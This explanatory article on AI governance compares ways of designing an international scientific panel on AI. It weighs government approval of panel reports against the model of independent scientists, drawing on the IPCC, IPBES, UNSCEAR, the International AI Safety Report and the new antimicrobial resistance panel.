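# How to design an international scientific panel on AI: governmental, multi-stakeholder, independent and NGO-housed models

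## What a scientific panel does and which design choices define it

An international scientific panel on AI is a group of experts who review the existing research on artificial intelligence and tell governments what researchers know, what they dispute and what remains uncertain. Two such efforts are under way. The United Nations General Assembly created the 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN AI panel) in August 2025. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report (the Safety Report), which the UK government first commissioned in 2023. People often compare both with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has assessed climate research for governments since 1988.

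The idea of an "IPCC for AI" dates from 2018. President Emmanuel Macron of France proposed one that March, according to *Why We Need an Intergovernmental Panel for Artificial Intelligence* (Miailhe, 2018), an early essay in its favour. In June the *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (Government of Canada, 2018) called for an international study group, and in December the two governments presented the plan at a G7 conference in Montréal. It met opposition at once. Chivot's *French Proposal for an “IPCC of AI”*, an article for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argued that such a panel would hold back international cooperation. The plan became the Global Partnership on AI, a group of countries that sponsored AI research. The OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, later absorbed it. Interest revived after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. *Proposal for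 an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023), by a group of technology executives and policy experts, set out design principles for a body modelled on the IPCC. UN member states agreed in September 2024 to set up their own panel and created it eleven months later.

### Assessment, research, regulation and advice

Panels of this kind produce scientific assessments, in which appointed experts review existing research on a question and write up the result for decision-makers. They do no new research. *Policy directed by science*, from Brazil's national climate panel (PBMC), explains that the IPCC takes no climate measurements. The IPCC reviews the thousands of relevant papers that appear each year and points out where scientists disagree.

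Proposals for AI panels have tended to go beyond this definition. Suleyman and his co-authors proposed a panel that would help produce measures of AI progress where no agreed ones existed. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), Ho, Barnhart and colleagues suggested that a "Commission on Frontier AI" could organise conferences and publish research agendas, because there was so little research on the risks of advanced AI for it to review. A panel that took on these tasks would need more staff and money than one that only reviews existing research.

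Scientific panels assess evidence and leave setting and enforcing rules to regulators. The clearest example is the UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR), established in 1955. Its scientists evaluate how much radiation people receive and how it affects them. Other bodies, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, use those findings to shape safety standards. *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (Velasco, Fournier-Tombs et al., 2025) credits this separation with protecting the committee's neutrality through decades of geopolitical tension. It also means that UNSCEAR has to rely on others to act on its findings.

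Assessment is harder to separate from advice. Advisers recommend a course of action, which assessors are not supposed to do. The IPCC (2010) described its goal as providing information that is "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". Suppose governments are debating whether developers should publish the weights of their AI models, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. A policy-relevant sentence would be "Once a developer has published a model's weights, it cannot recall them, and users can remove the safeguards." A prescriptive sentence would be "Governments should forbid developers to publish the weights of the most capable models."

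Under the IPCC's governing principles, reports should be "neutral with respect to policy" but may deal objectively with facts that bear on particular policies. An AI panel following the same rule could estimate how much a ban on publishing model weights would reduce misuse and how much it would hinder independent researchers, but it could not say whether the ban was worthwhile.

People disagree about where informing policy ends and prescribing it begins. A chart drawn for the IPCC's 2001 report, and later known as "burning embers", used colour to show how serious the effects of climate change would be at each level of warming. A reviewer for the US government thought that even implying the evidence could support a judgement of what was "dangerous" came close to prescription. Other reviewers complained that the chart showed danger starting at too high a level of warming. An AI panel that ranked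 risks by severity could expect similar objections.

Governments that agree on the facts can still want different things. The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025) treats global technical consensus as a prerequisite for any worldwide commitment to protect people from AI harms. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) makes the more guarded claim that shared understanding came before progress on climate, biodiversity and radiation but does not guarantee that states will cooperate.

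### The choices that define a panel

Anyone setting up a panel has to make eight decisions, roughly in this order. Most of the examples below come from comparisons of existing bodies by Velasco et al. and Pouget et al.

1. Who founds it. A General Assembly resolution carries the endorsement of all 193 UN member states, but the Assembly can take years to get to a new problem. UN agencies can also act by themselves. They created a joint group on marine pollution whose 15 to 20 experts convene quickly, though its recommendations then have to pass through several agencies.
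2. Who sets the scope. UNSCEAR keeps away from the economic benefits of nuclear technology. That spares it many arguments and leaves a large part of what governments care about to someone else.
3. Who nominates the experts, and who selects them. These can be different people: governments may put names forward without having the last word on who serves. In UNSCEAR, 31 designated states each nominate their own.
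4. Who writes, and from what material. The biodiversity panel, IPBES, accepts Indigenous and local knowledge and "grey literature" (government reports, studies by charities and other work outside the journals) where its experts find it credible. The IPCC leans much more heavily on peer-reviewed papers.
5. Who approves the text. IPCC governments approve the summary line by line. UNSCEAR's governments review drafts but do not approve them.
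6. Where the secretariat sits. The secretariat is the permanent staff that organises the work, together with the organisation that employs them. The UK's AI Safety Institute did this for the first Safety Report, and Pouget and colleagues doubted that the UN could easily match its technical knowledge.
7. Who pays. UNSCEAR draws on the UN's regular budget, which is stable but small. IPBES has a trust fund, which gives it flexibility and obliges it to keep raising money.
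8. How often it reports. A full IPCC cycle takes five to seven years. The UN AI panel has to report every year.

Four models recur in the debate about AI, and each amounts to a different set of answers.

| Model | Who founds it and sets the scope | Who picks the experts | Who settles the final text | Nearest example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governmental | Member states | Governments nominate them | Member states approve the summary | IPCC |
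| Multi-stakeholder | Governments, with companies, civil society or technical bodies | Each group has seats or rights of nomination | The groups together, under agreed rules | The panel Canada and France planned in 2018 |
| Independent | Governments, through a public mandate | A chair or appointing authority | The scientists | The Safety Report |
| NGO-housed | A science council, scholarly society or conference | The host body | The scientists, under the host's rules | A report run by the International Science Council (proposed) |

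Few real bodies fit a single row of the table. IPCC scientists write the full reports, and governments get involved at the summary. UNSCEAR resembles a governmental panel in how it gets its experts and an independent one in how it finalises its text. IPBES is intergovernmental but seeks the views of other groups throughout its work. The mandate that the Prime Minister of Canada published for the Canadian-French panel promised to involve industry and civil society, but the panel was to write its reports "at the request of its members", a rule that could equally have suited a governmental body. Velasco and colleagues think the most effective bodies blend approaches. It is therefore more useful to debate the individual design choices than the labels.

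### Four tests, and why they conflict

The usual standard for judging these choices comes from *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. David Cash and colleagues found that efforts to put science to use were more likely to work when the information was salient, credible and legitimate at the same time. *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, an earlier working paper by Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002), defines these terms more fully.

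Credibility is whether an audience believes the science is sound. Few officials can check that, so they go by signs such as who took part and whether the organisation has been right before. Legitimacy is whether the audience thinks the process was fair and took account of its interests and circumstances. Salience, or relevance, is whether the information bears on a decision somebody has to make. Each audience judges all three for itself, so a report that satisfies officials in Washington may not satisfy officials in Nairobi.

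Doing well on two of the tests does not make up for failing the third. The Global Biodiversity Assessment in the 1990s answered questions that the parties to the biodiversity treaty had little interest in, and they largely ignored it. In the IPCC's early years, participants from developing countries objected to how few of their scientists were involved. Sometimes designers can do little to prevent a failure. More than 400 experts worked on an international assessment of agricultural science between 2005 and 2008, but the United States, Canada and Australia still rejected its final report, which criticised industrial farming. Velasco and colleagues attribute the rejection to economic interests and entrenched policy positions.

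A panel on AI must meet a fourth test, agility, which is how quickly it can publish and then correct itself. Cash and colleagues treat timeliness as part of salience, which works well enough when the facts change slowly. But an AI panel can choose the right question and still report on systems that nobody uses any more.

A step that helps a panel meet one of these tests often makes it harder to meet another. If officials help frame the questions, the report is more likely to cover what they need, but outsiders may suspect that politics has influenced the science, which would harm the scientists' reputation. Inviting more countries makes the process seem fairer to them, but it also adds topics and time-consuming rounds of comment.

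Some steps help in several ways at once. When a panel dominated by rich countries recruits scientists from poorer ones, it may gain missing knowledge, ask better questions and win acceptance from more governments. Cash and colleagues describe something similar in south-west Nebraska. Farmers and water managers chose the questions for a model of the local aquifer, such as what would happen if the authorities capped pumping, and government and university scientists built the model under peer review. A local water district and a farm adviser acted as go-betweens.

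That example also shows the limits of the framework. Cash and colleagues drew on water management, El Niño forecasting, agricultural research and fisheries, mostly in regional settings where users could meet the scientists. A panel reporting to 193 governments does not have that advantage. They admit they have no formula for striking the balance, so the tests are good for finding weaknesses in a design but much less useful for choosing between two designs with different weaknesses.

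### Why AI is harder to assess than climate

Much of the best evidence about AI belongs to the companies that build it, whereas climate scientists work largely from public data and peer-reviewed literature. *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*, a 2024 article on the OECD's AI policy site, reports that industry produced 51 notable AI models in 2023 and academia 15, and that over 70 per cent of new AI PhDs were going into industry. Companies also hold most of the data on how people use their systems and the effects of that use. A panel has to ask the companies for this evidence, and they have commercial and legal reasons to share it selectively.

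Even the public evidence often lacks peer review. AI researchers move fast and publish important work without waiting for a journal, so the first Safety Report cited sources that no journal had reviewed. Miailhe noted in 2018 that the grey literature on AI ranged from reports by national academies to scaremongering. An AI panel therefore has to do much of the initial screening that journals do for IPCC authors, with fewer people and less time than the IPCC has.

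Results also go out of date within months. In 2023, Ho and colleagues described models that had been at the frontier a year earlier as outdated. The IPCC, by contrast, was created nearly a decade after the scientific meetings that led to it, and its first report took another two years. Forecasting is also hard because AI researchers have no widely accepted equivalent of a climate model. According to the OECD article, expert estimates of when AI would reach given levels of performance could differ by decades or even centuries.

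Rival states also regard AI as a strategic asset, for both economic and military reasons, so a finding about what the leading systems can do is also a finding about who is ahead. Climate policy has its own economic conflicts, but governments do not generally regard the physics of the atmosphere in that way. Pouget and colleagues draw a contrast with UNSCEAR, whose light-touch arrangement works partly because radiation science is fairly stable. Ho and colleagues add that a robust discipline buffers the IPCC against political interests, and that AI has nothing comparable.

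Some critics conclude that an IPCC for AI is premature. According to *International AI Institutions*, a literature review published by the Institute for Law & AI, Roberts argues that almost two decades of international assessments came before the IPCC, and that scientists agree much less about some AI risks than they did about the climate. This is a reason not to expect an early consensus, but a weaker reason to wait, because governments are making decisions about AI anyway. A panel would still help them even if it could only establish which questions nobody can yet answer. Ho and colleagues thought the aim of such a panel worthwhile in most circumstances but doubted that a commission with broad political representation could build scientific consensus effectively. They suggested that the pace of change might call for nimbler panels with less political authority.

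## The case for a panel run by governments

Supporters of the governmental model care mostly about what officials do with a report after publication. A government can easily ignore a report by outside scientists, but this is harder if it helped set the outline, commented on the drafts and sent a delegation that agreed to the summary. *Governmental Approval*, a book chapter on the IPCC, quotes Rajendra Pachauri, then the IPCC's chair, telling an audience in 2009 that their governments had approved its latest report and therefore "have full ownership of its contents". Chris Field and Vicente Barros, who had both served in the IPCC's leadership, wrote in 2015 that approval sessions create widely shared ownership of climate science, which is a key source of the reports' influence.

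All three helped to run the IPCC, so they had reason to think well of it. Bommasani (2025) gives it similar credit in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, despite wanting an academic conference to build that consensus. Bommasani traces the IPCC's credibility to governments' deep involvement in choosing experts and setting the scope. That supports involving governments early, but does not show that they should also approve the text.

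### What governments gain by taking part

Officials learn by commenting and negotiating. Under the IPCC's rules, each government sends one combined set of comments on a draft report, so someone in each capital has to read the draft, consult the ministries concerned and settle their differences. On AI, those might include the ministries of defence, industry and education, which do not usually read the same reports. Pouget and colleagues consider the consensus-building politically valuable in itself, partly because the people involved also work on domestic policy and take part in other international talks.

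Approval also narrows what governments can argue about later. Suppose they are negotiating common rules for testing powerful AI models, and every delegation has already approved the sentence "Current tests cannot show reliably that a model lacks a dangerous capability." A government can still object that the rules cost too much or favour another country's companies, but disputing the sentence would be awkward. *Governmental Approval* describes a general expectation that nobody will question the summary's statements once governments have approved them.

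In a fact sheet on its procedures, the IPCC (2024) also describes approval as a dialogue between the people who write the reports and those who use them, and claims that line-by-line discussion makes the summary as direct, clear and unambiguous as possible. The wording matters because few people read the full reports. According to *The Politics of Approval*, a study of the IPCC, the summaries are its most widely circulated products, and their sentences turn up in ministers' speeches, news coverage and negotiations. This wide use also gives governments a reason to argue over the wording, and they don't always try to make it clearer.

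### The recommendation to the UN

Pouget and colleagues applied this reasoning to AI in August 2024, the month before UN member states agreed to set up a panel. Their paper, from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and the Oxford Martin School, grew out of an expert workshop that July. Its first recommendation was that the UN should use its unusual ability to bring governments together. Scientists and policymakers would produce the UN's reports jointly, much as they do in the IPCC, over a cycle of several years.

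The reports would also cover more than the risks of the most advanced systems. Many governments worry at least as much about missing the economic benefits of AI, including those of China, France and low-income countries, according to Pouget and colleagues. Pouget and colleagues suggested separate working groups so that every member state would find something useful, whatever its level of AI development. The exact list of topics would be a compromise between governments.

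They warned against the obvious alternative, a purely technical UN panel led by scientists. They thought it might dilute the material on AI risks, because the UN covers many issues and lacks a secretariat with enough technical knowledge. It would also lack the legitimacy that comes from involving the whole UN membership. The result could be a less expert version of the Safety Report with little extra political weight.

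The argument about legitimacy is more convincing than the one about depth. A broad remit and a thinly staffed secretariat would cause the same trouble for a panel run by governments. Pouget and colleagues also concede that such a panel would be slower and less scientifically independent, and they want a separate report by independent scientists to make up for this. They admit that copying the IPCC might be too ambitious, since later bodies have not become as influential and the IPCC has become more politicised.

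### How the IPCC produces a report

Governments can run a panel without having officials write the science. The procedures of the IPCC (2013) give officials a more limited role, which changes from one stage to the next.

Every IPCC report begins with a scoping meeting, at which experts draft an outline. Governments, observer organisations and members of the IPCC's Bureau nominate the people who attend. (The Bureau is the group that member governments elect to lead the scientific work. Each of the three working groups, on physical science, on impacts and adaptation, and on cutting emissions, also has its own Bureau.) The plenary then decides whether to go ahead with the report and agrees its scope, outline, schedule and budget. A government that wants to keep a subject out of the report has its first chance here, before work on the text begins.

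Governments and observer organisations then nominate authors, and the Bureau of the working group makes the selection. The Bureau may also choose people it knows through their publications, so a government cannot exclude a scientist just by declining to nominate them. It aims for a range of scientific views, a balance of men and women, and a mix of newcomers and experienced authors. Each author team should have at least one member from a developing country and normally two or more. Afterwards the Bureau explains to the plenary how it made its choices.

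The authors write a first draft, which other experts review, normally for eight weeks. Governments and experts then have at least eight weeks to comment on the second draft and a first draft of the summary for policymakers. Where scientists disagree and both sides have significant support, the authors have to set out both views. They must answer every comment on the first and second drafts in writing, and the IPCC later publishes the answers (IPCC, 2024). The authors can therefore refuse a change that a government presses for at this stage, and anyone can read their reasons.

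Governments then send written comments on the final draft of the summary, and delegations meet the authors to approve it line by line. According to Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?*, the sessions last a week and often run through the night. The authors check that each new wording still agrees with the underlying chapters. Because every member government can attend the working group's session, the full plenary can then only note substantial disagreements and accept the report. It cannot change the summary.

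The IPCC has three levels of endorsement, and they differ a great deal in how closely governments look at the text.

| Text | Level | What governments agree to |
|---|---|---|
| Summary for policymakers | Approval | Every line |
| Main text of the synthesis report, which combines the findings of the other reports | Adoption | Each section, about a page or less at a time |
| Full report of a working group | Acceptance | That the report is comprehensive, objective and balanced |

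The full report, which can run to thousands of pages, therefore gets the lightest treatment. Its lead authors are responsible for the content, and its cover carries a notice that governments have accepted it "but not approved in detail". After acceptance, the authors may correct small errors. They may make larger changes only to make the chapters consistent with the summary, and they must list those changes in writing. This means that wording negotiated by governments can end up in the scientists' chapters.

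The IPCC's principles (2013) don't give any one government a veto over a summary. Governments must make every effort to reach consensus, but if they fail, dissenters explain their views and can have them recorded, in the document itself if the disagreement is scientific and in the record of the session if it is about policy. In practice, delegates try hard to avoid recorded dissent, and a persistent objector can get a sentence dropped. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* reports that Saudi Arabia got a line on fossil fuels dropped this way.

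### What IPBES and the chemicals panel changed

IPBES, founded in 2012, has a partly deserved reputation for being more open than the IPCC. It accepts Indigenous and local knowledge, and it translates each summary into the six official UN languages before governments give their final comments, with the experts checking the translations. For a report on a single region, the governments of that region approve the summary before the whole plenary does.

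However, IPBES relies on governments more than the IPCC does when choosing authors. No more than 20 per cent of the authors it selects may be nominees of scientific organisations and other stakeholders, so a team of 50 would normally include at least 40 government nominees. The Multidisciplinary Expert Panel selects the authors, and governments also control its membership. The Stockholm Resilience Centre's *IPBES is looking for new members of its Multidisciplinary Experts Panel* (2021) describes how member states propose candidates, regions nominate them and the plenary elects 25.

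A panel that relies on governments for nominations can have too few candidates to choose from. Yojana Sharma, writing for the news site SciDev.Net, reported tough negotiations over the first IPBES expert panel, which took five members from each of the UN's five regions. Delegates told her that governments had put forward fewer candidates than expected. IPBES has since adopted a procedure for seeking more nominations when the first lists are unbalanced, according to its guide to producing assessments.

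IPBES's written rules for approving summaries are as strict as the IPCC's. They define approval as detailed, line-by-line discussion and agreement by consensus. Pouget and colleagues thought IPBES governments typically examined summaries in less detail than IPCC governments did, which may be true of some meetings.

The IPBES fast track is more useful for AI. For an urgent topic, the plenary can skip the full scoping exercise and let a small team of experts outline the work. Governments and experts then review the first draft together, which saves a separate round. But the plenary still has to approve the summary, so even an urgent report has to wait for member states to meet.

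At the end of talks in Uruguay in June 2025, governments chose the same basic model for a new panel on chemicals, waste and pollution. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 15–20 June 2025* (2025), a plenary of states governs the panel and endorses its reports. The five UN regions nominate an expert committee, which helps to define each report and selects the people who prepare it. Non-governmental organisations may observe the committee but cannot vote or block a consensus.

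Delegates argued for most of the week about what should happen when states cannot agree. Some wanted a vote as a last resort, because otherwise one country could use the consensus rule as a veto. Others thought voting on science would damage the panel's legitimacy. Developing countries had asked at the start for equal representation and for decisions by consensus, which would prevent larger or richer blocs from outvoting them. Delegates agreed to decide matters of substance by consensus unless the panel's rules of procedure provided otherwise. They left parts of the panel's objective unsettled.

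The first plenary went badly. Delegates from 127 member states met in Geneva, and by the last day they had agreed on only 12 of the 50 draft rules of procedure in their second reading, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 2–6 February 2026* (2026). Without rules they could not adopt an agenda, and they failed to set up a trust fund or fix a date for the next session. Colombia proposed borrowing the UN Environment Assembly's rules for the week. Many members supported this, but Saudi Arabia (speaking for the Asia-Pacific group), Russia, Brazil and others opposed it.

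This counts against the claim that taking part makes governments more committed, because governments had spent more than three years designing the panel and then could not open its first meeting properly. But one session is weak evidence against a model that the IPCC has used for six rounds of assessment, and the dispute in Geneva was over procedure, not scientific text. Governments that set up an AI panel should agree on its rules before the first meeting, including how to break a deadlock.

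### A faster version for AI

In *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) tried to keep governments involved without giving each one control over the text. The proposal, which shares an author, Robert Trager, with the Carnegie paper, came out in April 2025, while UN member states were negotiating over a first draft of the panel's founding resolution. Morse and her co-authors wanted to replace the draft's committee of 40 people, who would serve in a personal capacity, with a council of 40 states.

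The General Assembly would elect the council for three-year terms. Each region might have three or four reserved seats, with the rest open to any state, and the countries with the most advanced AI would by custom always have a place. The council would approve the choice of experts and the annual report, and might also advise on the budget. Morse and colleagues point to similar arrangements in other technical fields. The International Civil Aviation Organization's 36-state council appoints its expert body, and the International Atomic Energy Agency's 35-state board approves updates to its safety standards.

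A committee of 15 to 20 experts would write the annual report. People who currently work in government or industry, or who earn significant consulting fees from either, could not join, but former employees could. The UN Secretary-General would propose a list of members for the council to approve. Four working groups, each with 15 to 20 outside experts, would sit below the committee and cover capabilities and risks, effects on society, access to AI, and sustainable development. Up to three people in each group could have ties to industry, because companies know things about their systems that nobody else does.

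Any state on the council could record its dissent in a footnote to the experts' text, much as a state can attach a reservation to part of a treaty. The council would need a two-thirds majority to change the wording. It would aim to approve the finished report by consensus, but two thirds would be enough.

Suppose all 40 states vote. Two thirds of 40 is 26.7, so a motion needs 27 votes, and 14 states can block it. Under a strict consensus rule, one state could. (Morse and colleagues do not say how they would count abstentions. If only the votes cast mattered and 30 states voted, 20 could carry a motion and 11 could block it.)

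The two-thirds rule protects the experts much more when the council votes on amendments than when it votes on the whole report. Suppose the experts write that current models can help people with little training carry out cyberattacks, and ten governments dislike the sentence. They would need 17 more votes to change it. Without those votes, they could add footnotes, but the sentence would stay. In the vote on the whole report, however, they would need only four more governments to withhold approval until the other members agreed to soften the sentence.

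How strong that threat is depends on what happens if the council does not approve the report, which Morse and colleagues do not specify. They call the experts' text "the default for adoption", which could mean that it is published unchanged if the council cannot agree, or only that it is the version the council votes on. A vote to reject the report would have little effect if it were published anyway, but otherwise 14 governments could block it. The founding resolution could settle this by setting a deadline after which the experts would publish their text with a note that the council had not approved it.

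A failed vote would block only the document with the most political weight. Each working group would still publish a report, an update six months later, and shorter papers on urgent topics, none of which would need the council's approval.

### The objection that governments are too slow

A cycle of five to seven years, like the IPCC's, would be too long for AI. Velasco and colleagues credit line-by-line approval with winning the support of all 195 participating governments, but they also list slowness among its drawbacks. Pouget and colleagues would leave urgent questions to the second report they propose.

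Morse and colleagues reply that a panel run by governments does not have to work at the IPCC's pace. They propose a one-year cycle for writing and approving the main report. The experts would start drafting it from the working groups' first reports and add later findings as they came in. The council would meet three times a year and would not need unanimity. Governments could still intervene on matters of broad concern, but otherwise the priority would be to publish on time.

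The IPCC's rules give some idea of whether this is realistic. They require at least six weeks for comments from experts, eight for comments from governments and experts together, and eight more for governments to comment on the summary. That makes 22 weeks, plus about a week for the approval session. Most of the five to seven years therefore goes on work such as planning, choosing authors, writing and revising. Governments account for some of that time too, since authors have to deal with thousands of comments.

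In a one-year cycle, however, 22 weeks would be more than two fifths of the time. An AI panel would have to shorten the comment periods or combine them, as IPBES does on its fast track. Shorter periods would be hardest on governments with few AI specialists, which often need the panel's help most. Morse and colleagues do not specify how long governments would have to comment.

Their proposal also gives up some of the shared ownership that Pachauri, Field and Barros valued. In any given year, 153 of the UN's 193 member governments would have no vote on the report. A government on the council that was outvoted could add a footnote and later truthfully tell other negotiators that it had never agreed to the finding.

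## The case for scientists deciding the text without government approval

Supporters of the independent model are happy for governments to commission an assessment, pay for it and comment on drafts, but they object to giving governments final approval of the text. A state that must agree to a text can bargain over it, and states embarrassed by the findings have the most reason to do so.

Suppose a panel finds that hackers working for one government have used AI models to break into foreign networks. If governments approve the summary by consensus, that government can withhold its agreement until the finding is worded more vaguely, much as Saudi Arabia got a line on fossil fuels dropped from an IPCC summary. If the scientists decide the text, the government can object but can't block the wording. The scientists also have less reason to be vague when drafting.

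Forecasts are even easier to bargain over than measurements, because a delegate can say that a probability looks too high without having to explain what is wrong with it. Pouget and colleagues mention accusations that the IPCC made overly optimistic predictions for the sake of political compromise. They expect independent writers to find it easier to forecast AI progress and describe possible futures. Governments need such forecasts because rules that take years to negotiate will apply to systems that do not exist yet.

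Independent scientists can also publish faster, because they don't need to hold an approval session and their chair can set a deadline and keep to it even if some governments are unhappy. The interim Safety Report came out in May 2024, only six months after the summit that led to it.

Other scientists may also trust the text more. In 2002 the US National Academies wrote that scientific bodies normally get their authority from expertise, independence and objectivity, and treat bias as a defect. UN bodies, by contrast, represent states, so they often give a balance of interests more weight than expertise. A summary edited by diplomats may therefore meet the UN's standard but not the scientists', even if the edits were harmless.

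### How the Safety Report works

The Safety Report is the main working example of the independent model in AI. The UK government commissioned it at the Bletchley summit in November 2023, with the support of 28 countries and the European Union, and asked Bengio to chair it. When the government announced the report's rules in February 2024, it cited the IPCC as an inspiration, but the rules are the opposite of the IPCC's on who decides the text. The rulebook, the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), gives the chair the final decision on the scope, the choice of writers and the wording. The rulebook covered only the first report, but the second edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), describes much the same arrangement.

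| Role | Who appoints them | Part in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | The UK government | Has the final decision |
| Writing group | The chair | Drafts the report |
| Senior advisers | The chair | Advise the writers and review the draft |
| Expert Advisory Panel | Participating governments and international organisations nominate members | Comments on drafts and may record dissent |
| Secretariat | The host institutions | Collects the panel's comments and coordinates edits |

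Governments take part through the Expert Advisory Panel. Some have nominated officials, as Canada did with its Chief Science Advisor, and others have nominated academics, as Brazil did with a computer scientist from the University of São Paulo. The panel meets at least twice during the writing and sees a near-final version. Bengio and his co-authors describe its role in the 2026 edition as "technical feedback only". The chair and the secretariat have to look for consensus among the panel's members, but if they fail, the chair decides and could keep a sentence even if every member objected to it. In practice, a chair who did that would risk losing the governments' cooperation, so the panel has more influence than its formal powers suggest.

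Under the Safety Report's rules, members who still disagree with the near-final version may have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix. Ireland's representative did this in the 2024 interim report. Pouget and colleagues recount that the short dissent "noted concern that the general tone of the report is excessively negative". In a line-by-line approval session, Ireland could have held out for a more positive summary. Instead, readers got both the original text and the objection. The rules do not give the writers a similar right to record dissent.

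The chair is supposed to choose writers from a range of backgrounds and fields, and the report lists their names. The 2026 edition had more than 30, from universities, think tanks and research institutes. Outside specialists reviewed the early drafts. The panel, the senior advisers and representatives of companies and civil society then commented on a combined draft, and the writers used the comments they thought appropriate. Bengio and his co-authors say that the writing team "jointly had full discretion" over the content under the chair's leadership, and that the chair has ultimate responsibility for the report. So it is unclear who would win a dispute between the chair and the other writers, although the 2024 rules would favour the chair.

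The rules allow sources that haven't been peer reviewed, as long as they are of high quality and the report acknowledges their limitations. The report may not recommend policies. Pouget and colleagues note that the first report relied only on published work and had no way to include classified or proprietary data. Editorial independence doesn't fill this gap, which is serious because companies hold so much of the evidence on AI.

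The 2026 edition gives some support to the case for independence. Its list of recent developments mentions evidence that "state-associated groups" use AI tools in cyber operations, which a government might want to remove. But the list does not name any states, so its inclusion is only weak evidence that independence made a difference. The edition also uses new research by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute to offer more specific scenarios. According to its summary, AI progress could plausibly slow down, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically by 2030. That is a fair account of the uncertainty, but the range is so wide that governments might well have approved it too.

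### The International Panel on AI Safety

Days before the Bletchley summit, Mustafa Suleyman and six other technology executives and policy experts proposed a permanent body with similar aims, the International Panel on AI Safety. The group included Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. They wanted the panel to have "independence from political interference".

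The panel would regularly evaluate what AI systems can do, what risks they pose and when they might reach technical milestones. It would cover only safety and security and leave other questions to other forums. It would have no power to regulate or make policy, because its proposers thought this would keep it out of politics and help governments trust it.

Unlike the Safety Report, the proposal has an answer to the problem of secret data. The panel would protect companies' intellectual property so that they felt comfortable sharing detailed information. This would give its scientists better evidence, but it could also make them dependent on the companies. A company that disliked a finding could share less data the following year, and outsiders could not check conclusions based on confidential information. The panel was meant to be free of commercial bias, but two of the proposal's authors,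 Amodei and Suleyman, were running AI companies at the time.

The proposal leaves the hardest parts of the design for further discussion, including long-term funding, broad international support and a suitable governance structure. Without those details, it describes what an independent panel should achieve more than how to build one.

### The UN's radiation committee

UNSCEAR, which the General Assembly created in December 1955, shows that an independent committee can last. The text of its reports does not need government approval, although governments supply data, commission the reports and review drafts. States have also always had a say in who sits on the committee. At the outset, India and the Soviet Union wanted to add several neutral and communist countries, including mainland China, and a compromise with the United States brought in Argentina, Belgium, Egypt and Mexico. Today 31 states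 name the experts, who meet every year to review documents prepared by a small secretariat in Vienna.

UNSCEAR reports directly to the General Assembly, which acknowledges its work in resolutions. In October 2024, one of the Assembly's main committees approved a draft resolution without a vote, commending UNSCEAR for its valuable contribution, according to EnPress Publisher's *Fourth Committee Considers Effects of Atomic Radiation* (2024). These resolutions let governments support UNSCEAR without negotiating over its estimates, such as the cancer risk from a given dose of radiation.

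The committee has also studied subjects that are sensitive for its members. It has twice assessed the radiation from the 2011 accident at the Fukushima nuclear plant, although Japan is one of its 31 member states (Japan's Ministry of the Environment, *United Nations Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR)*). This is evidence that the committee can study a topic even when it embarrasses a member state. It is weaker evidence that an unwelcome finding would survive, because its strength depends on what Japan wanted the reports to say.

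Pouget and colleagues doubt the same arrangement would suit a UN panel on AI, because AI changes faster than radiation science and its economic and security stakes are harder to leave out. They also think AI needs the whole world's attention, whereas UNSCEAR has seats for only 31 countries.

Some of these reasons are better than others. An AI panel could avoid many economic disputes by keeping its remit narrow. The 2026 Safety Report narrowed its scope by dropping bias, environmental effects, privacy and copyright to concentrate on risks from the most advanced systems. The speed of AI research is at least as much of a problem for government approval, because waiting for every state's consent will leave a report further out of date when it appears.

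Participation is a harder problem. If an AI panel copied UNSCEAR, 162 of the UN's 193 members would have no seat. Velasco and colleagues say that wealthy countries dominated the radiation committee in its early years and developing countries had little input. Adding seats would help, but a committee with an expert from every country would be too big to write a report. Pouget and colleagues accept that the UN could conceivably run their proposed independent report on UNSCEAR's model, but they would prefer that another organisation run it.

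### The panel on antimicrobial resistance

The same dispute has recently arisen in public health. Antimicrobial resistance occurs when bacteria and other microbes stop responding to the drugs that used to kill them. In September 2024 the General Assembly invited the World Health Organization, the Food and Agriculture Organization, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) and the World Organisation for Animal Health to set up an independent scientific panel on the problem.

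The first draft of the IPEA's founding document, in August 2025, disappointed many scientists. The European Society of Clinical Microbiology and Infectious Diseases complained in its *Contribution to the zero draft of the IPEA founding document* that the panel would have strong intergovernmental features, like the IPCC and IPBES. The society argued that the Assembly had known about both bodies and had still asked for an independent panel.

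The four organisations changed course in their draft of November 2025, which made a committee of 30 experts the panel's decision-making body. Global Strategy Lab's *GSL ESCMID IPEA Policy Brief* (2025) describes the new structure as simpler but notes that it gave governments less direct involvement. *Proposals for improving the Draft 1 of the Founding document*, a joint letter on the Center for Global Development's site, welcomed a "clear step towards an expert-led independent panel" but still described the structure as inadequate. ReAct, a network that campaigns on antibiotic resistance, criticised the process in *Give evidence real power* as hurried and said the experts' independence was insufficiently specified.

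The organisations launched the panel on 7 December 2026 at a conference in Abuja. They will look for the 30 experts through an open call, allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026) reports. The experts must disclose conflicts of interest and will serve as individuals, not as representatives of their governments or employers. Governments and other groups can propose topics. The panel will recommend interventions, which the IPCC and the Safety Report do not do. That may make its reports more useful, but governments may be less willing to accept recommendations from a committee they do not control.

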